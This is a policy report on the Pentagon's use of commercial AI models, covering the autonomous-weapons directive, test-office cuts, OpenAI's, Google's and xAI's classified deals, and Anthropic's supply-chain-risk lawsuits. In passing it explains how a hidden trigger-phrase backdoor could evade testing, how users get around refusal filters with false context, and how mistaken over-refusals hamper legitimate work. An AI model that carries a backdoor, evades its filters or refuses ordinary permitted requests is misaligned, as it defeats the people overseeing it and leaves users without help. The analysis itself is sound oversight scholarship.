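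The directive requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is often mistaken for a ban, but Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will decide.

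NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that "a human operator has always been in the loop" under the directive. This claim is hard to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous weapon, unless switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the process has four stages:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials review the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, currently holds the research post.
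2. The developers test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
3. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the undersecretary for policy review it again, this time with the undersecretary for acquisition. They check the test results, the training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring.
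4. Once the weapon is in service, its owners monitor it and test any changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews but must still be tested. The largest exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Most missile defence, the subject of the quarrel between Michael and Anthropic, should qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

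Much of this resembles a safety case. Under the directive, developers must reduce the probability and consequences of failure "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a system cannot meet the requirement by never firing. But the public text gives no acceptable failure rate and leaves the undersecretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This requirement is hard to reconcile with buying a general-purpose model for any lawful use. The Pentagon can comply only by defining and testing each use itself after the purchase.

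The directive leaves a larger gap in decision support because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A weapon whose own software prioritises targets is covered, but a language model that recommends targets to an officer may not be, because the officer passes the decision on to a separate weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting these steps should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring many more uses of commercial models under the directive's testing rules.

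Outside the directive, the requirements are less clear. The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, but must align it with Hegseth's January strategy. According to LawAI, which analyses AI law, the defence act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it already uses. This assessment could cover the staff chatbots and planning tools that the directive leaves out.

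On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the 2023 text.

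A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested system to cause such an incident, so that an ally would withdraw permission for US bases or flights. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of decision-support software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as a welcome chance to tighten the definitions, which people often confuse.

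### Cuts to the independent test office

The military services test most of their own weapons, and they usually want the weapons to pass. So for more than 40 years the Pentagon has had an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard.

Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that the office would go from about 94 staff to 46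 and lose 100 to 200 contractors. Hegseth expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites different figures, which come from GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO found that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173, but the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost six.

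GAO also found that some of the remaining staff now handle programmes in areas where they lack expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Oversight of new, fast-moving projects is especially limited. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" fast track, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work there. Staff told GAO (2026) that the services could use the fast track to avoid some tests.

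GAO's conclusion that the cuts to DOT&E "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" carries more weight than the accounts from the office's current leadership and a former director, because GAO had a year of results to examine and no stake in the reorganisation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, describing a continued mission to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations, but the office answers to Hegseth. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, predicted that the cuts would stop it from meeting its obligations to Congress, but CBS News reported his prediction within days of the announcement.

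It is hard to tell how much the cuts affect the testing of language models. The office focuses on weapons, so a staff chatbot or a separate intelligence tool may never have been on its list. But the Pentagon has lost people who know how to design realistic trials just as it is adopting a technology that needs many such trials.

### Fresh evidence for every new model

Evidence about one version of a model is only a starting point for judging the next. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that the directive never defines how large a model update must be to trigger one, or how often a model that keeps learning must be re-evaluated. A new release of a language model may differ from the old one in almost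 every parameter and still give similar answers on most tasks, so an official could reasonably call the change substantial or minor.

Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to show that each one is ready. The Pentagon can reuse the claim, the test software and much of the argument from one model to the next, and rerun thousands of prompts overnight. A command can also run the new model alongside the old one and record the new model's answers without acting on them. At the illustrative headquarters with 1,000 proposals a day, this would produce 3,000 realistic trials in three days.

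Finding out which answers are right takes the most time. Checking 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about a week's work for a dozen people. That fits into 30 days if the Pentagon has a dozen qualified people for every important use. In a war, though, the right answer may be impossible to get because a vehicle has moved or nobody can visit a site.

The case for moving quickly is still strong. The White House argues that bureaucracy under previous administrations kept advanced technology from US troops while competitors continued to deploy their own. Delay can also lead to deaths when the new model is better. If it would cut the share of wrong targets in the illustrative headquarters from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, each day of waiting means ten more wrong proposals. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of these would miss one a day, so a month of testing would mean 30 more uncaught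 errors.

But the new model might have a hidden fault that raises the share of wrong targets to 5 per cent. Using it immediately would then lead to three more uncaught errors a day than using the old model. If a month of testing would have found the fault, but nobody noticed it during a month of use, immediate use would be better than waiting only if the chance of such a fault were below one in four. A quick test that finds most serious faults, followed by close monitoring, would often be better than either waiting a month or not testing.

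This reasoning works for frequent errors of limited harm. It helps much less with a fully autonomous weapon whose worst failure could kill dozens of people or start a war. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 100,000, testing would require 300,000 realistic trials, and no one can run that many on each new model in 30 days outside a simulation, which depends on its own assumptions. The Pentagon would have to keep an older model, limit what the weapon can do or accept a risk it has not measured.

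Some evidence comes only from use, because testers cannot anticipate every way a tired officer will misread a model's answer, or every trick an enemy will try. The sensible response is to start with uses where mistakes do little harm and to expand as the evidence improves, which requires someone to record the errors.

Trump's June order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, both to change their procurement rules so that the newest models arrive rapidly and to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The order also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The public may never see the test methods, because the order provides for publication only "where appropriate".

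## OpenAI's agreement and the other classified-network deals

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing. In late February 2026, OpenAI instead accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause, the kind Anthropic had refused, and said it would prevent the uses it objected to by controlling where its models ran and which requests they would answer.

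OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began the talks on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, according to Metz in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Altman announced a deal on 27 February, within hours of the supply chain risk designation. Earlier that day, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) had reported that Altman supported the limits Anthropic was defending.

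OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines for the use of the company's technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens for "social credit". OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI also said it had previously stayed off classified networks because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It published no test results to show what had changed. On 4 March its US national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had a three-month implementation period to settle the technical mechanisms and the specific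 uses. Signing before that work is finished is defensible if nobody uses the model until it is.

### What each layer could prevent

OpenAI describes four layers of protection.

| Layer | What it could prevent | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only hosting | A drone carrying its own copy of the model | A model in a data centre that sends targets to weapons |
| Filters run by OpenAI | Requests that look forbidden | Forbidden requests that look ordinary |
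| OpenAI staff with security clearances | Misuse that they see and recognise | Misuse outside their view |
| Contract terms based on existing law | Uses that both sides consider illegal | Lawful uses that OpenAI objects to |

Cloud-only hosting means the model runs in data centres and not on "edge" devices, such as the computers on board an aircraft or drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model at the edge. That is true of a drone that must keep working while an enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working data link could receive its targets from a model thousands of miles away, and a missile aimed at fixed coordinates needs no link to the model after launch. Cloud hosting also doesn't stop a model from recommending targets to an officer.

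The filters are part of what OpenAI calls its safety stack. They include classifiers, which are programs that check whether a request or an answer breaks a rule. OpenAI says it runs and updates them itself. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told employees that the company would also choose which models to deploy, and that the government would not make it override a model's refusal. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude Gov, so OpenAI was right, at least in that case, that a rival had reduced its technical safeguards and relied mainly on a usage policy.

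How much a filter helps depends on its error rates, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the forbidden ones but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. If the filter blocks everything it flags, those legitimate requests fail. If people review the flags instead, at five minutes each, they would need about 84 hours of work a day, and a forbidden request may go through before anyone looks at it.

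Some of those people could be the cleared engineers and safety researchers whom OpenAI promises to keep "in the loop", though that phrase is misleading if it suggests that they approve each use. Altman told employees in early March that they do not "get to make operational decisions", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*. An employee who supported the US-Israeli war on Iran, which had begun on 28 February, but opposed the January raid in Venezuela would have no say in either.

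These staff may still help judge whether the model is ready. An OpenAI engineer inside the Pentagon might know how the model tends to fail and see how it performs on classified work, and so could warn that it is bad at a particular task. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) says the Pentagon is willing to hear such advice.

### The terms on autonomous weapons

The published contract terms on weapons are narrower than OpenAI's red line. They bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. For a weapon with that approval, the Pentagon could argue that no policy requires human control, so the clause does not apply. OpenAI would then have to rely on its hosting and filters to enforce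 the red line.

The terms also repeat the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before AI is used in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. This is the only known term in any of the classified-network agreements about whether the model works well enough, and it does not cover decision support outside such systems.

Amodei objected that Hegseth could rewrite the Pentagon's policy on human control on his own. OpenAI answers that its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published text partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, so the update that President Trump ordered in June should not loosen OpenAI's terms on testing. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without giving a date. A general provision elsewhere in the agreement might settle which version applies,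 but Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot judge how the contract freezes these policies without the full text. Freezing the 2023 directive also keeps in place a rule that allows autonomous weapons.

### The "safety theater" memo

Amodei attacked OpenAI's approach in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's employees, which leaked on 4 March. He wrote that in military applications, safeguards of this kind are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks the facts that determine whether a use is acceptable, such as whether a person will review its answer before a weapon fires, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans, and whether those people agreed to share them. He added that users can often get around a refusal by giving the model false information about the data.

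The argument also applies to a classifier that receives only the same text. A request to rank 50 vehicles by their likely threat looks the same whether the list goes to an analyst or straight to a drone. The Pentagon could label each request with the source of the data and the name of the person who will check the result, but the classifier would then depend on the Pentagon's honesty. The labels would help most against a single official breaking the rules, because that official would have to leave a false record. They would help much less if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved the use and OpenAI disagreed with them.

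The layer probably works better against mass surveillance than against autonomous weapons, where one ordinary-looking answer can be enough for a forbidden use. Profiling millions of people would take an enormous number of similar requests, and OpenAI might notice the pattern even if each request looked harmless.

Amodei's percentages were impressions, not measurements. He also led a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, and he later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have answered the "safety theater" charge directly. Its published defence, which predates the leak, is that the filters work together with cloud hosting, cleared staff and the contract. This reasonably answers the claim that filters sometimes fail, but cleared staff do not solve the problem of missing information unless they can see what happens to the model's answers.

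### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI's original terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. They also required the Pentagon to follow existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). They did not mention Amodei's main concern, the data on Americans that the government can legally buy.

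Employees of OpenAI and Google had already signed a letter on 26 February urging their executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. After the deal, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he did not think it "was worth it". Protesters chalked criticism on the pavement outside the company's San Francisco offices. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes Altman admitting that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned a few days later and wrote that the company had announced the agreement before defining its guardrails.

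On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment to the agreement that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

These were real concessions. The clause on purchased data goes further than "all lawful purposes" because it restricts something the law allows. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies may matter even more, because they are the obvious agencies to analyse data on that scale. OpenAI could still sign a separate agreement with them later. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said the new language was a significant improvement with regard to surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons.

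Tillipman questions two parts of the wording. The ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The word "intentionally" could also exempt surveillance that happens as a by-product. For example, an analyst looking for a foreign agent might ask the model to trace every phone that passed near an embassy in Washington. The result might include the movements of thousands of Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was looking only for one foreigner.

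Amodei wrote in his memo that, near the end of their talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Days later the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause on purchased data. Metz reported that some observers took this as evidence that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was political. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. He was referring to the terms before the amendment. The two clauses may also differ in substance, since the phrase Amodei quoted concerned the analysis itself, whereas a breach of OpenAI's clause depends on what the user intended.

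### What happens when the model refuses

A clause that allows every lawful use is hard to reconcile with a filter that blocks some of those uses. The published terms don't make clear which takes precedence if OpenAI's filter rejects a lawful request. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January demand for models without usage policy constraints as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

A document that became public in September 2026 supports that reading. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause requesting a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The clause was in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. A separate document indicates that both sides signed the expanded version on 6 February,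 three weeks before the classified deal.

OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause at OpenAI's request. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The terms the two sides signed are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

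The request may have had a legitimate purpose. A military doctor asking about blast injuries or a planner asking about a missile's range needs an answer, and the CDC had run into unhelpful refusals when it used the commercial version of Claude. But a single target for the refusal rate covers both these mistaken refusals and the ones that enforce a red line, so a supplier could meet it by removing both.

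### Google, xAI and the eight-company announcement

xAI agreed to put Grok on classified systems a few days before OpenAI made its deal. Lewin said that the Pentagon's contracts with both companies referred to existing laws and included "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, by contrast, describes xAI as having signed "without apparent restrictions". The text of xAI's agreement is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether its safety mechanisms amount to much.

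Google followed on 27 April, amending its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access to its models for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The known terms come from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that relied on an unnamed source. CGTN (2026) carried Reuters' summary. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

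Google's clause mentions target selection, which OpenAI's does not. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the reported terms don't define "appropriate". The final condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the clause would permit mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

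On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, and Reflection is an NVIDIA-backed start-up. The eight companies are to provide AI for networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

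| Supplier | Known terms on autonomous weapons | Known terms on surveillance | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI says it controls them |
| Google | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Covered by the same sentence | Google must help adjust them on request |
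| SpaceX (xAI) | Reference to existing law | Reference to existing law | "Mutually agreed", with no details |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The announcement made the deals sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising details. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies were already authorised to run on the classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

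The choice of Reflection is especially hard to assess because the company had not publicly released a model. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked what criteria Reflection had met. She also asked how the Pentagon checks AI-produced targeting information and how it compares suppliers' models for a given use. The Pentagon may have tested Reflection's technology privately, but the only evidence of progress in its announcement was the number of people using GenAI.mil.

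Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former policy adviser at the Pentagon, welcomed the agreements as "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that access to several models would let users compare their answers and learn that the systems behave differently. This could reduce automation bias, since two conflicting answers show that at least one needs checking. Comparing answers helps less when both models make the same mistake. Kahn also said the Pentagon needs to train its staff to resist automation bias if the tools are to have any real effect at scale.

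### The protests at Google

On 27 April, the day Google signed, more than 560 of its employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work of this kind. In 2018, a letter with over 4,000 signatures helped end Google's part in Project Maven. This time fewer employees signed, Google's rivals had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just shown how it might treat a supplier that refused.

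Google replied that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This statement is close to the contract's wording, so it does not address the complaint that Google cannot enforce that wording.

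Turner left the company and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July. Turner had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed it, but Turner says Google never evaluated it. According to Turner, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". This could be literally true, because Google had already dropped its list of forbidden applications in 2025.

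Other departures followed. A Google director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on managing electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her fear of technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Firmer terms might have met Turner's objection, which was largely about enforcement, but Liguori objected to the purpose of the work, which no filter or contract clause could change.

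On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to allow a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith.

After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. Declining to build a product is a stronger limit than a contract clause restricting its use, because no one has to monitor compliance. That limit is harder to maintain with a general-purpose model, since the Pentagon or another contractor may be able to adapt it to a task its developer declined.

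### Who can detect a breach, and who can stop it

If a model is used on a classified network in a way its contract forbids, the supplier may never find out. If it does, the two sides may still disagree about whether the use was a breach. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Metz that it can be debatable whether a system has been used for mass surveillance, and that the most OpenAI could do is cancel its service and sue for damages.

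Suing may not be simple either. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The 2025 agreements with the labs are "other transactions", which fall outside the law that governs those disputes, so a supplier has only the procedures it negotiated. Cancelling may also be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was available.

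A filter works sooner because it can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. How much power this gives a supplier depends on who operates the filter.

| Arrangement | Who could detect a breach | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy alone, as with Claude Gov | The Pentagon, its inspectors or Congress | Complain, end the contract or withhold new models |
| Filters under the supplier's control, as OpenAI describes | The supplier as well, if the filter recognises the use | Block the request immediately |
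| Filters that the government can have adjusted, as reported for Google | The supplier, for as long as the filter stays on | Object, without a right to veto |
| An open model that the Pentagon runs itself | The Pentagon, its inspectors or Congress | Very little |

The last arrangement matters because, according to Michael, the Pentagon's new suppliers include providers of open-source models. An organisation that has its own copy of a model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less often.

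OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Whether it can depends on how much of the classified traffic its cleared staff can see, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Because the Pentagon is an important customer, OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to overlook a problem, unlike an inspector general with access to the same records.

OpenAI's description of its agreement implies that a supplier that runs its own filters has more power over operations than one that hands over a model. Anthropic could not change or shut down Claude once it was on a classified network, but OpenAI can update a filter at any time, and a faulty update could accidentally block requests during an operation. For an officer facing a missile attack, a mistaken refusal could be as harmful as a wrong answer, so evidence that the system is ready would have to cover the filters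 as well as the model.

This makes the Pentagon's accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto look odd. Within hours of cutting off Anthropic, which could not stop an operation, the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI, which apparently could. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a supplier disabling its model during an operation. That seems true of the contract, under which the Pentagon interprets the law, but not of the technology as OpenAI describes it. The unpublished terms may restrict how OpenAI can change its filters. Or the Pentagon may have cared less about a technical block than about a supplier claiming the right to judge its operations, a right Altman had disclaimed.

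OpenAI's power also depends on the Pentagon continuing to use its models. Altman told employees he hoped having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If a filter blocks a request, the user can switch to another company's model on the same network if that model will answer it.

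## The supply chain risk designation in court

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth invoked two laws that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. He could instead have ended Anthropic's contract and bought another company's model. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court. On largely the same facts, it won in San Francisco in August 2026 and lost in Washington a month later.

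### Two laws and two lawsuits

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, as part of the defence act for fiscal 2011. Lawmakers worried that the global market in information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The law lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence, command or weapons.

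The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency refuse to buy information technology from a supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The main guide to how the law works is now *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Anthropic's challenge.

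Both laws require officials to first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They also define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
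| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law covers everything a contractor does. A shipbuilder could not put an excluded model into a warship's command system, but it could still use the model to write advertisements for its ferries.

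Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because no single court could review both designations (last row of the table). Hegseth had made a separate designation under each law, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its opening brief in Washington.

### From a social media post to a removal order

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

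Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to the model. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. No official had yet made a formal finding that Anthropic posed a risk.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to all contracts with defence companies. (The California court dates this order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the Washington opinion, gives 6 March.)

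More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

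These are a litigant's forecasts, and the government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. But a court had blocked most of the measures by then, so the growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done, though it suggests that the narrower exclusion under section 4713, which remained in force, did much less damage.

### Michael's memo and the technical record

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. The memo is dated Monday 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it contains the government's entire rationale.

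Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system). He complained that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", and that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

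Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government did not contest their description of how Claude works.

| Michael's concern | What the court record contains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could shut Claude down or alter it during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a delivered model, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts |
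| Claude could drift | A delivered model is static, and Anthropic can only replace it with a newly trained one |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government reported no evidence of tampering |
| A future version could contain a vulnerability | The Pentagon decides when to install a new version |

The government's position changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to its model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other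 black-box model.

The remaining fear was that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it. This is technically possible, and the Pentagon's tests could miss it. Suppose a saboteur trained a model to fail only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, which appeared in one prompt in 100,000. Testers who tried 3,000 realistic prompts would have about a 3 per cent chance of coming across it. The government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, which counted against it in court, but the lack of evidence does not prove that the tests would catch a determined saboteur.

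However, Google, OpenAI or xAI could poison a model in the same way. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon had to argue that the company was less trustworthy than its competitors.

The technical record is also consistent with a more ordinary problem, which is that Anthropic decides during training which requests Claude will decline, and Claude then declines them wherever it is deployed. This possibility played a large part in the Washington case but little in the California one.

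### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On 26 March, Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

Lin ruled against the government on three main grounds in her final judgment on 27 August. The first was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press.

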